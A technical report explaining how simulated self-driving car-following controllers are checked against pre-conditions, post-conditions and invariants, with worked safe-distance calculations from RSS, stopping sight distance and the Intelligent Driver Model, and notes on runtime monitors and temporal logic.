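# Checking Pre-Conditions and Post-Conditions of Self-Driving Controllers in Simulated Car-Following

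## What does it mean to check a driving controller against pre-conditions and post-conditions?

The controller of a self-driving car is the program that turns information about the road into steering, acceleration and braking commands. Engineers test controllers in simulators before using them in traffic. One way to judge whether a simulated drive went well is to check it against safety rules written in two parts. The pre-condition describes the situation in which a rule applies, and the post-condition describes what must be true afterwards. For example, if the self-driving car (the ego vehicle) is at least the safe distance behind another vehicle in the same lane and that vehicle brakes, the ego vehicle must stop without touching it.

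The ego vehicle is the car whose controller is under test. The lead vehicle is the one directly ahead of it in the lane, and the gap is the distance from the front of the ego vehicle to the rear of the lead vehicle. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the ego vehicle can avoid a collision, given stated assumptions about how hard the two vehicles brake and how long the ego vehicle takes to respond.

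A program can check this rule against a recorded drive. It searches the positions and speeds for a moment when the lead vehicle starts to brake with enough room behind it, follows the record until the ego vehicle has stopped, and reports whether the gap ever closed to zero. If the ego vehicle was already too close when the braking began, the rule does not apply, and even a crash would not break it. A car that always tailgates therefore passes this check, but the pass is vacuous because the pre-condition was never met. Detecting tailgating takes a different rule, which requires the ego vehicle to keep enough distance.

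### Where the two-part form comes from

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for pre-conditions and post-conditions in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. He wrote P {Q} R, now called a Hoare triple, where Q is a program and P and R are statements about the values of its variables. The triple means that if P is true when Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. For instance, if x is at least 0 and the program adds 1 to x, then x is at least 1 afterwards. Hoare credited the approach to Robert Floyd, who had worked it out for flowcharts.

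Hoare wanted these triples for proofs. He proposed that programmers deduce a program's behaviour from its text, using axioms and rules of inference. Programmers of the time instead tried a program on a fair variety of cases and, once it seemed to work, believed that it always would.

A triple covers only programs that finish, such as a routine that sorts a list. A driving controller repeats the same loop until someone switches the car off, so we have to choose another point after which the post-condition should hold. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, turned rules from the UK Highway Code into automatic checks. They tied most of these checks to a reference point, which is a time step in the recorded drive at which a chosen event happens, and the post-condition applies to the steps that follow. For the braking rule,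 the natural reference point is the moment the lead vehicle begins to brake.

(Their use of "pre-condition" differs from Hoare's, which can confuse a reader who moves between the two. One of their examples is that a car's indicator must have been flashing for some seconds before the car crosses into an exit lane. If it was not, the car is at fault. In Hoare's usage, a missing pre-condition only means that the triple promises nothing, and the braking rule works that way.)

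Bertrand Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) treats the two conditions as a contract between a piece of code and whatever code calls it. In Meyer's example, a customer gives a Paris courier a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier has no obligation. Similarly, a broken pre-condition is a bug in the calling code, while a broken post-condition is a bug in the routine it called. Eiffel, the programming language built on these ideas, could also check pre-conditions on entry to a routine and post-conditions on exit while a program ran, and raise an exception when one failed. This runtime checking, which Meyer saw mainly as a debugging aid, meant that conditions of the kind Hoare had used in proofs could also serve as tests.

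Only half of the blame rule applies to a car. The controller is responsible for the post-condition, much as the courier is responsible for delivery, but there is no caller to be responsible for the pre-condition. The traffic brings about the pre-condition, and in a simulator the tester arranges the traffic. If the lead vehicle never brakes in a thousand runs, the tester has failed, and the runs don't show whether the controller meets the post-condition. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of random test generation in *STADA*, a method for generating driving tests from two-part rules. They note that random generation can produce many runs that never meet the pre-condition and so have little value for testing the rule.

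### Checking one run at a time

Computer scientists call this kind of checking runtime verification. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. A program called a monitor reads a trace of the run and gives a verdict. In car-following, the trace is the recorded sequence of positions, speeds and other values. A monitor can work online, while the car drives, or offline, on a stored recording. It only detects violations, and replacing the controller's unsafe action with a safer one is a separate step called enforcement.

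Other methods cover every possible run. Model checking, for example, examines all executions of a mathematical model of the system. In Leucker and Schallhart's terms, a monitor checks whether one trace belongs to the set of acceptable traces, whereas a model checker checks whether every trace the model can produce belongs to that set. Monitoring often takes much less computation, and it needs only the trace, not a model of the controller.

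Runtime verification gives very precise information about the observed run but covers few runs, according to *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network on the subject. *Runtime Monitoring*, a guide from the research institute AIT that uses automated valet parking as its example, adds that analyzing individual traces cannot by itself give confidence that a system is correct. For example, if a monitor confirms that the ego vehicle stopped safely when the lead vehicle braked from 25 m/s with a gap of 60 m, that verdict is correct but doesn't show whether the ego vehicle would have stopped safely with a gap of 55 m. The same limit applied to Hoare's programmers, who tested a fair variety of cases.

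Still, checking explicit conditions catches bugs that a looser test would miss. In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues (2021) fed altered messages to a range of robots and vehicles and looked for misbehaviour. One of the systems, a platform for unmanned ground vehicles, came with a written safety specification. They found 27 distinct bugs in it, 22 of which they detected only by checking safety conditions, not by waiting for the software to crash. Because the inputs were deliberately bad, the figure doesn't show how often a controller misbehaves in ordinary traffic, but it does show that software can make a vehicle behave unsafely without crashing.

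### Three meanings of "invariant"

The title of that last paper includes the word "invariant", which causes confusion in this field because different authors use it for three different things. All three uses appear in work on car-following.

Zizyte and colleagues define an invariant as a computable property that must always hold. Harper and colleagues use the word in the same way, for a condition that every time step of a trace must satisfy, and they list invariants separately from pre-conditions and post-conditions. In car-following, the obvious example is that the gap between the cars must be greater than zero. A monitor can test each time step on its own, and no event has to trigger the check.

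Riaz and Niazi (2017), in *Validation of Enhanced Emotion Enabled Cognitive Agent Using Virtual Overlay Multi-Agent System*, use "invariant" to mean a pre-condition and its post-condition taken together. Their simulated car has a controller built around an artificial "fear" level, and one of their invariants is that if the distance between the two cars is very small, the fear level of the car behind is high or very high. This usage comes from Niazi's *Towards A Novel Unified Framework for Developing Formal, Network and Validated Agent-Based Simulation Models of Complex Adaptive Systems* (2017), which builds on Meyer's contracts. It defines an invariant as a guarantee that whenever the pre-conditions hold, the simulated system will change so that the post-conditions come to hold. By this definition, the braking rule at the top of this section is an invariant.

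The oldest of the three meanings is the loop invariant, which comes from Hoare's rule for programs that repeat. If a condition is true before a loop starts, and each pass through the loop preserves it, it is true after any number of passes. Hoare's example is division by repeated subtraction. To divide 17 by 5, the program starts with a remainder of 17 and a quotient of 0, then repeatedly subtracts 5 from the remainder and adds 1 to the quotient. The remainder goes 17, 12, 7, 2 while the quotient goes 0, 1, 2, 3, and at every stage the remainder plus 5 times the quotient is 17.

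A car under computer control also runs in a loop, in which the controller decides, the car moves, and the controller decides again. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) use this structure to prove that a model of the ego vehicle never collides, however long the trip. The loop invariant is roughly that the gap is large enough for the ego vehicle to stop in time even if the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can and the controller reacts as late as the model permits. Requiring only a gap greater than zero would be too weak, because an ego vehicle doing 30 m/s one metre behind a stationary car meets that requirement but will hit the car within a twentieth of a second. If every control cycle preserves the stronger condition, the gap never reaches zero.

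A report that "the invariant held" may mean that a monitor found no bad step in some recorded drives, or that someone has proved a model contains no bad step at all.

### The simulated task

Car-following can be modelled with few variables. In the model Prebet and colleagues use, two cars share a single straight lane, and each has a position, a speed and an acceleration. The gap between them depends only on their positions and the length of a car. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed, and each can accelerate and brake only so hard.

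At the start of each control cycle, the controller reads the current state and chooses an acceleration, and the cars then move until the next cycle. Prebet and colleagues assume only that a cycle never exceeds a fixed maximum length. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, studied the controller in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, where the default step is 0.03 seconds. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 0.9 m in that time. If the cycle lasted a full second, the car would cover 30 m, and the lead vehicle could have been braking for most of that distance before the controller responded.

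Some formula or program has to choose the acceleration. Traffic researchers have written many such formulas, called car-following models, and a widely used one is the Intelligent Driver Model. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. Its inputs are the ego vehicle's speed v, the gap s, and the approach rate Δv, which is the ego vehicle's speed minus the lead vehicle's. Its output is an acceleration:

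acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, a is the maximum acceleration, and b is a comfortable rate of braking. The driver's desired gap, s*, is the sum of a standstill gap s₀, the distance covered in a time headway T, and a third term that grows when the ego vehicle is closing in on the car ahead. When the actual gap is much larger than s*, the car speeds up towards v₀. When the gap is smaller than s*, the last term in the brackets dominates and the car brakes.

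*The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a page that accompanies an online traffic simulation, lists typical values of 120 km/h for the desired speed, 1.5 s for the headway and 2 m for the standstill gap. It also describes a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s² as realistic. With these values, an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m behind a lead vehicle doing a steady 15 m/s, has a desired gap of about 67 m. It is too close, so the formula gives a deceleration of about 0.94 m/s². The simulator holds that deceleration for one time step of 0.1 s, after which the ego vehicle's speed is 19.9 m/s and the gap is 49.5 m. It then repeats the calculation from the new state, and a few thousand such steps make a trace.

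Treiber and colleagues describe the model as collision-free because its braking rises steeply in an emergency. This is true of the equation, but I would not rely on it for a real car. If an ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s with a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead, constant braking of 10 m/s² would just avoid a crash. With comfortable braking set at 2 m/s², their approximation for this case gives 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity and far more than a road car's tyres can deliver. The equation also leaves out any delay in the car's response.

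The Intelligent Driver Model is a simple hand-written controller, meaning that a person chose its formula or rules. Autoware's speed control is also hand-written and is based on PID control, a standard scheme that corrects the speed according to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Even hand-written code can be hard to analyse. Autoware's version adds filtering and uses past values, and Ishii left that function as a black box in the most detailed of the formal models. Riaz and Niazi computed their car's fear level with fuzzy logic, a way of writing rules with graded terms such as "high" and "very high".

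Prebet and colleagues examined two learned controllers, both neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results. They note that a conventional controller usually returns one action, while a network often returns a probability for each available action. Nobody wrote a safe distance into these networks that a reader could look up. A monitor can still apply the same braking rule to either kind of controller, because it uses only the trace.

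The simulators differ a lot in how much of the world they include. NetLogo, which Riaz and Niazi used, is a general platform for modeling many simple interacting agents, which can represent cars or other things. The two neural networks were trained in highway-env, a reinforcement learning environment for highway driving. Saha and colleagues ran their tests in CARLA, a three-dimensional driving simulator with road networks, intersections and other traffic. Ishii ran Autoware both in a lightweight simulator that comes with it and in AWSIM, which adds a physics engine.

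## How much distance does a safe following rule require?

The braking rule applies only if the ego vehicle is at least the safe distance behind the lead vehicle, so a program needs a number for that distance before it can check the rule. When road engineers design a bend or the crest of a hill, they use a simpler version of this distance, which is how far ahead a driver must be able to see to stop in time.

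### Stopping sight distance

Engineers call this length of road the stopping sight distance. TxDOT's *4.11 Sight Distance*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation's guidance on road design, gives a formula for a vehicle that has to stop before it reaches a stationary object:

SSD = 1.47Vt + 1.075V²/a

Here V is the speed in miles per hour, t is the driver's reaction time in seconds, a is the deceleration in feet per second squared, and the answer is in feet.

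The first term is the distance the vehicle covers from when the driver sees the object until the brakes come on. It is speed multiplied by time, and 1.47 converts miles per hour into feet per second. The second term is the braking distance. A vehicle that slows from speed v at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its original speed, so it travels v²/2a. The factor 1.075 combines the 1/2 with the unit conversion.

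TxDOT assumes a reaction time of 2.5 s and a deceleration of 11.2 ft/s² (about 3.4 m/s²), which roughly 90% of drivers exceed. With these values, a vehicle at 30 mph travels 110 feet during the reaction time and another 86 feet while braking. At 60 mph, the reaction distance doubles to 221 feet and the braking distance quadruples to 346 feet. The total stopping distance at 60 mph is 566 feet, which TxDOT rounds up to 570. On a 6% downhill slope, it rises to 638 feet.

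Researchers who test simulated cars have also used this idea. Riaz and Niazi used stopping sight distance in their 2017 study of a car with artificial fear. Harper and colleagues used the UK Highway Code's version of the two terms, thinking distance and braking distance. They drew each distance as a shape on a map in front of the car, with a length that depends on the car's speed.

The reaction time and deceleration are estimates of how people drive. The current American values rest on data from the late 1990s, according to *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance* (Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). In *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025) presented newer data from a study that recorded more than 3,400 American drivers on real trips. In crashes and near-crashes, the mean reaction time was 1.3 s, and 90%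 of drivers reacted within 2.2 s. Savolainen and colleagues recommended a design reaction time of 2.2 s and a deceleration of 11.8 ft/s² on rural or fast roads and 15 ft/s² on slower urban ones. At 60 mph this would cut the design distance from 570 to 525 feet. The research programme's report, TRB's *Acceleration, Deceleration, and Stopping Sight Distance Criteria for Geometric Design of Highways* (2024), offers criteria for future editions of the national design manual.

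Even the longer distance is not the worst case. Using the same recordings, Savolainen and colleagues calculated that drivers at 60 mph would need 305 feet on average, but one in a hundred would need more than 691 feet.

Stopping sight distance, however, is usually far too long to use as a following distance. At 25 m/s (56 mph), TxDOT's values give about 154 m. The ego vehicle would need that much room if the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, but a moving vehicle also travels some distance while braking.

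### The safe distance in RSS

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) derived a safe following distance that accounts for the lead vehicle's motion. This distance is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules they developed at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident, although other drivers may still hit it.

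Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s when the lead vehicle suddenly brakes. The derivation assumes the worst case for each vehicle until both have stopped.

The lead vehicle brakes as hard as the tester assumes it can, say at 8 m/s². If it was travelling at 25 m/s, it stops after 25²/(2 × 8) = 39.1 m. Harder braking would leave the ego vehicle less road to stop in.

During its response time, here 0.5 s, the ego vehicle has not yet begun to brake and may be accelerating at up to 2 m/s². At a steady 25 m/s it would travel 12.5 m in that time. Accelerating at 2 m/s² adds ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m and raises its speed to 26 m/s.

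The ego vehicle now brakes. The calculation uses its guaranteed deceleration, which may be much less than its maximum. If the guaranteed deceleration is 4 m/s², the vehicle needs another 26²/(2 × 4) = 84.5 m to stop from 26 m/s.

Altogether the ego vehicle travels 97.25 m while the lead vehicle travels 39.1 m. To avoid a collision, the ego vehicle has to start at least 58 m behind. In general:

safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

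Here v and w are the speeds of the ego and lead vehicles, ρ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, b is the ego vehicle's guaranteed braking, and B is the lead vehicle's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

The formula compares only the vehicles' final positions, which is enough if the ego vehicle brakes no harder than the lead vehicle. In that case, once the ego vehicle is faster, it stays faster, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. If the ego vehicle can brake harder, the gap may be smallest before both have stopped. For example, let the ego vehicle brake at 8 m/s² and the lead vehicle at 5 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula gives zero, but the ego vehicle closes in by 2.9 m before its speed drops to the lead vehicle's. A tester who uses such values must also check the gap at the moment the speeds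 match. Mistakes are easy to make here, and *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error in the original derivation.

RSS also specifies what the ego vehicle must do when the gap falls below the safe distance, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the proper response. During the response time, the vehicle may do anything except accelerate harder than the assumed limit. After that, it must brake at the guaranteed rate or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped while the gap is unsafe.

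They prove by induction that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front. A drive alternates between safe and unsafe stretches, and no collision can happen while the gap is safe. Each unsafe stretch begins from a gap that was just large enough, so the proper response gets the ego vehicle through it and into the next safe stretch. The proof assumes that the lead vehicle never brakes harder than B and never reverses. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, later used a theorem prover to prove the absence of collisions.

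### One drive, two verdicts

Suppose the speeds and the lead vehicle's braking stay the same, but the ego vehicle can be sure of braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4. Its braking distance from 26 m/s falls to 42.25 m, and the safe distance falls from 58 m to 16 m.

Both braking figures are believable. Savolainen and colleagues studied crashes and near-crashes on rural and higher-speed roads and found that drivers braked at 6.2 m/s² on average, with a tenth of them braking at 3.6 m/s² or less.

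The choice can reverse the result of a check. In a recorded drive, for example, both vehicles might be travelling at 25 m/s with a gap of 30 m. If the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle responds after half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², the ego vehicle hits the lead vehicle because it needed a gap of about 36 m.

If the tester assumes 4 m/s² of guaranteed braking, the safe distance is 58 m. The 30 m gap is shorter than that, so the braking rule doesn't apply, and the program records a vacuous pass despite the crash. The gap breaks a separate rule against tailgating, so the controller's fault is following too closely. If the tester assumes 8 m/s², the safe distance is 16 m. The gap then satisfies the tailgating rule, but the braking rule applies and the program records a failure, so the fault is braking too weakly.

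Starting from the 58 m case, a response time of 1 s raises the safe distance to 78 m, and a lead vehicle that can brake at 10 m/s² raises it to 66 m. The formula also varies between papers. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) uses a version with no response time and accounts for delays elsewhere in its model. For the speeds and braking rates of the 58 m case, that version gives 39 m. A report that a car "kept the RSS distance" is hard to interpret without the formula and the parameter values.

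### Time headway and time to collision

Drivers and traffic engineers often use simpler measures, such as time headway, defined here as the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. This is how long the ego vehicle would take to reach the spot where the lead vehicle's rear is now. The two-second rule taught to drivers is a minimum headway of 2 s.

That rule is a special case of the safe distance. If both vehicles have the same speed and brake equally hard, and the ego vehicle doesn't accelerate during its response time, the two braking distances cancel and only vρ is left. Two seconds of headway is then exactly enough for a driver who takes two seconds to respond, but it is too little if that driver's brakes are weaker than those of the car ahead.

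Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. It is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed, and it is defined only when the ego vehicle is faster than the vehicle ahead.

The table applies these measures to four situations. The last two columns use the worked example's parameters, with guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² in the first and 8 m/s² in the second.

| Ego speed | Lead speed | Gap | Time headway | Time to collision | Safe distance (4 m/s²) | Safe distance (8 m/s²) |
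|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 10 m | 0.4 s | none | 58 m | 16 m |
| 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 50 m | 2.0 s | none | 58 m | 16 m |
| 25 m/s | 10 m/s | 50 m | 2.0 s | 3.3 s | 91 m | 49 m |
| 10 m/s | 25 m/s | 5 m | 0.5 s | none | 0 m | 0 m |

In the first row, time to collision gives no warning because the gap isn't closing. But if the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle does the same half a second later, they collide after 2.75 s, with the ego vehicle still moving at 7 m/s. Time to collision is useful once a conflict has started, but it is a poor measure of whether a steady gap is long enough.

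Headway has a different weakness, because it ignores the lead vehicle's speed. The second and third rows have the same headway, but in the third the lead vehicle is much slower and the ego vehicle needs over 30 m more distance. In the fourth row, a fast car has just pulled in 5 m ahead of a slow ego vehicle. This breaks the two-second rule, but the lead vehicle is pulling away, and its stopping distance is so long that the ego vehicle could not hit it under these assumptions.

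A minimum headway also rests on assumptions about braking, stated or not. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) sets a minimum of 1.7 s for an adaptive cruise controller, which is 42.5 m at 25 m/s. In its model, the lead vehicle never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s², about as gently as a driver slowing for a distant red light. If the lead vehicle could brake at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle could be guaranteed to brake at only 4 m/s², 42.5 m would be too short.

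### When a crash is already unavoidable

Testers can also use the safe distance to exclude situations where a crash is unavoidable. Chou and colleagues note that a tester can trivially force a violation of the rule "do not crash" by having a slow car cut in just ahead of a fast one. Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 25 m/s and a car doing 10 m/s moves into its lane 10 m ahead. Even if the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay, it needs a gap of 15²/(2 × 8) ≈ 14 m to slow to the other car's speed without hitting it. No controller limited to that braking could avoid the crash without leaving the lane, so the crash can't be used to judge the controller under test.

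Chou and colleagues separate such cases with a controlled invariant set, a set of states from which the controller always has some action that keeps the vehicle inside the set, whatever the other vehicle does within its assumed limits. (A loop invariant is stricter because it must hold after every action the modelled controller may take.) The largest collision-free set of this kind contains every state from which the controller can still guarantee safety. From any state outside it, the lead vehicle could force a crash, although one isn't certain.

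The braking rule's pre-condition serves a similar purpose, using a formula. An IEEE presentation (2022) describes the same restriction in IEEE 2846, the engineering association's standard on assumptions for automated driving. In the standard's car-following scenario, a frontal collision must be avoidable and the ego vehicle must not need an emergency manoeuvre.

When a driver cuts in too close, RSS holds that driver responsible for creating the dangerous situation, according to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*. But the car behind, here the ego vehicle, must still make what Mobileye calls a minimal evasive effort, such as moderate braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define this duty more exactly. If the other car is not responding properly and the ego vehicle can avoid the collision with a manoeuvre, it must do so, provided it doesn't neglect its duties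 towards any other car. When planning the manoeuvre, it may assume that the other car will carry on as it is.

A test based on the braking rule alone would miss this duty. Suppose the slow car cuts in at 30 m instead of 10 m. With 8 m/s² of guaranteed braking, the safe distance is 49 m, so the braking rule doesn't apply. Yet if the slow car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle needs only about 22 m to respond and slow down. A controller that still hits the slow car has failed, but the test would record a vacuous pass. The tester needs a second rule for cut-ins. Its pre-condition is that a car has entered the lane inside the safe distance but a collision is still avoidable, and its post-condition is that the ego vehicle avoids the collision and restores a safe gap.

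A car can satisfy every RSS rule, and so be blameless, and still be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car boxed in on a highway, which can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. They write that a car forbidden from entering such situations would have to stay in the parking lot. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), a paper on motion planning, also states that no single car can ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour.

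### Are worst-case distances too long for dense traffic?

A following distance based on worst-case assumptions may be too long for a busy road. At 25 m/s, with cars 4.5 m long, a lane carries about 1,400 cars an hour with 58 m gaps and about 1,650 with the two-second rule. A 58 m gap also encourages other drivers to move into it, and each time one does, the ego vehicle has to drop back again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the harder they assume the lead vehicle can brake, the fewer real cases fall outside the model, but the more defensively the car drives. If they assume that the lead vehicle can stop instantly, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. In the worked example, the safe distance then becomes 97 m and the lane carries fewer than 900 cars an hour. The researchers accept that traffic could not flow normally under this rule.

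They reply that the parameters should be reasonable rather than extreme, and that a computer usually responds faster than a person and can brake more effectively than a typical driver. *Vision Zero* (2019), in which the developers of RSS adapt it to driver-assistance systems, repeats that the model should allow agile driving and not block traffic. The arithmetic partly supports them, since a lane with 16 m gaps could carry about 4,400 cars an hour.

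However, the 16 m gap is safe only if the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². It may not be able to on a wet or icy road, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the parameters can change with the conditions. The proof also fails if the lead vehicle brakes harder than the assumed maximum, which the ego vehicle cannot know in advance. The reply therefore shows that the formula need not block traffic, but it makes the choice of parameters more important, because every metre saved depends on a more favourable assumption.

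### Which values are in use?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because the values determine what one road user may assume about another. In January 2022, IEEE's presentation could list only two such assumptions in regulation. German rules for automated vehicles let developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems treated any braking demand above 5 m/s² by the system itself as an emergency manoeuvre.

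IEEE 2846, which followed in April 2022, requires developers to consider a maximum braking rate for the lead vehicle but does not specify the rate. The working group's web page, IEEE's *WG*, lists a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, that gives guidance on identifying suitable values. It also lists an amendment to the standard that was awaiting publication. The standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, so a developer has to allow separately for a sensor that overestimates the gap.

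A tester could combine the two regulatory figures by assuming that the lead vehicle brakes at 10 m/s² and the ego vehicle at 5 m/s². At 25 m/s, with the response time and acceleration used above, the safe distance would be 49 m, almost the same as under the two-second rule. But neither figure was meant for this calculation, and 5 m/s² is the level at which emergency braking begins, not the braking a particular car can guarantee on a particular road.

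## How is a rule checked against a simulated drive?

A program can check the braking rule against a drive once the tester has chosen values for the safe distance and turned every term in the rule into something the program can measure. For instance, "directly ahead" needs a geometric test, and "starts to brake" needs a threshold.

### From a written rule to a measurable one

Harper and colleagues developed a procedure for this translation while working on the UK Highway Code. One clause of Rule 163 tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. Harper's team first rewrote the clause as a question for an outside observer: how far apart are the two vehicles when the overtaking car begins to cross the centre line?

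They then replaced each vague term. "Begins to cross" became every time step at which the rectangle around the car overlaps the centre line. "Too close" became any gap shorter than the thinking distance plus the braking distance, which is about 17 m at 25 mph by their formula. Finally, they have a person compare the result with the original wording, because they see no other practical way to verify it. A single Highway Code rule can need five to ten such translations.

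Some clauses can't be checked this way. Under Rule 163, drivers should also use their mirrors and glance into the blind spot, but a car's position and speed don't show whether its controller did anything equivalent. Harper and colleagues left such clauses for later work because checking them would require the controller to report its own reasoning.

Other clauses omit the minimum following distance. Virginia's traffic code forbids drivers to follow "more closely than is reasonable and prudent". Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues (2025) wrote this rule in a formal language in *Scene Flow Specifications*, but someone still has to define "too close" before a program can check it. The Highway Code formula would set the minimum gap at about 63 m at 25 m/s, compared with 58 m in the earlier RSS example.

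### Four types of assertion

An assertion is a logical expression that a program checks against the car's behaviour. Harper and colleagues sort assertions by when they must hold. The table lists their four types, with car-following examples written for this report.

| Type | When the condition must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | At every time step | The gap is greater than zero |
| Execution condition | At the reference point | When the ego vehicle moves in behind a new lead vehicle, the gap is at least the safe distance |
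| Pre-condition | Before the reference point | Before the ego vehicle speeds up, the gap has been at least the safe distance for 2 s |
| Post-condition | After the reference point | After the lead vehicle starts to brake, the ego vehicle brakes within its response time |

Pre-conditions and post-conditions can be temporal or physical. A temporal condition involves a period of time. For example, a car that starts indicating for a highway exit must enter the exit lane within a set time, so a car that indicates too early violates the condition. A physical condition involves a place or a state. For example, the indicators must already be on when the car reaches the last sign before the exit.

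A car can fail one of these pre-conditions, so something else has to determine when a rule applies. Harper and colleagues use the reference point for this, along with conditions on the type of road, so that the program doesn't apply highway assertions in a town. In their scheme, the safe distance in the braking rule would therefore become part of the reference point.

### Recording the drive and finding the moments

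Harper and colleagues store each drive in a database that can handle maps and shapes. Before the run, they load the road layout as a set of lane segments. At each time step, the simulator adds the position and orientation of every vehicle, and the database computes speeds, distances and braking distances from these. Each assertion is a query, written in the database language SQL, that returns pass or fail. To find which lane a vehicle is in, the query tests whether the vehicle's rectangle overlaps the lane's shape. In car-following, the same test can identify the lead vehicle as the nearest one ahead that overlaps the ego vehicle's lane.

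The program also has to recognise events. The lead vehicle "starts to brake" if it is not braking at one step and is braking at the next. Longer events need a longer sequence. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) describes a search for cut-ins in recorded driving that looks for three events in order: another vehicle drives in the lane to the right, then is partly in the ego vehicle's path, and then is fully in the path and closer than a set distance.

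### Three overtakes and nine verdicts

Harper and colleagues tried their method on Rule 162, which tells drivers to make sure the road is sufficiently clear before they overtake. The clear distance a driver needs depends on the vehicles' speeds and on how sharply the driver pulls out and cuts back in, so the researchers modelled the manoeuvre and derived a formula for that distance.

In the CARLA simulator, a car overtook a parked one at 25 mph along a preset path while another car approached at 25 mph in the opposite lane. The three runs differed only in where the oncoming car started. One overtake was safe, one was a near miss with less than 1 m to spare, and one ended in a head-on collision. For each run, the program compared the distance to the oncoming car at the start of the overtake with the distances that relaxed, nominal and aggressive drivers would need.

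| Run | Distance to oncoming car | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76.4 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss | 58.3 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Collision | 35.6 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The preset path was close to the nominal style, and the verdicts in the nominal column are correct for all three runs. In the aggressive column, a drive that came within a metre of a crash passes, because an aggressive driver would have had enough room (40 m), but this car was not driving aggressively. In the relaxed column, the safe drive fails. A tester who can't see the controller's plans has to guess its style, and in two of the three runs the guess changes the verdict. Three runs on one straight road demonstrate the method but are too few to show how often it would be wrong.

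### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Many researchers write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if":

- "Always p" is true if p holds at every step from now on.
- "Eventually p" is true if p holds now or at some later step.
- "Next p" is true if p holds at the following step.
- "p until q" is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

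Classic linear temporal logic describes infinite sequences. Because simulations end, Woodlief et al. and Saha et al. use LTLf, a variant for finite traces. A program can turn an LTLf formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one step at a time.

An automaton with three states can check the rule "never too close for two steps in a row". It starts in a normal state and moves to a warning state when the ego vehicle is too close. At the next step, it returns to normal if the distance is fine and otherwise moves to a failure state that it cannot leave.

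LTLf works with true and false statements and counts time in steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) can also compare measured quantities and put limits on time. In STL, the braking rule might look like this:

always ( if the lead vehicle starts to brake and gap ≥ safe distance, then for the next 7 s, always gap > 0 )

An ego vehicle that travels at 25 m/s, responds after 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² stops after 6.75 s, so seven seconds is long enough.

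The next table shows an example calculated by hand, not data from an experiment. Both vehicles start at 25 m/s, 60 m apart. The lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from 1 s, and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² from 1.5 s. The safe distance uses the same parameters as the 58 m example.

| Time | Lead vehicle's braking | Lead speed | Ego speed | Gap | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m/s² | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 60.0 m | 58.2 m |
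| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 60.0 m | 58.2 m |
| 2 s | 8 m/s² | 17 m/s | 23 m/s | 56.5 m | 65.7 m |
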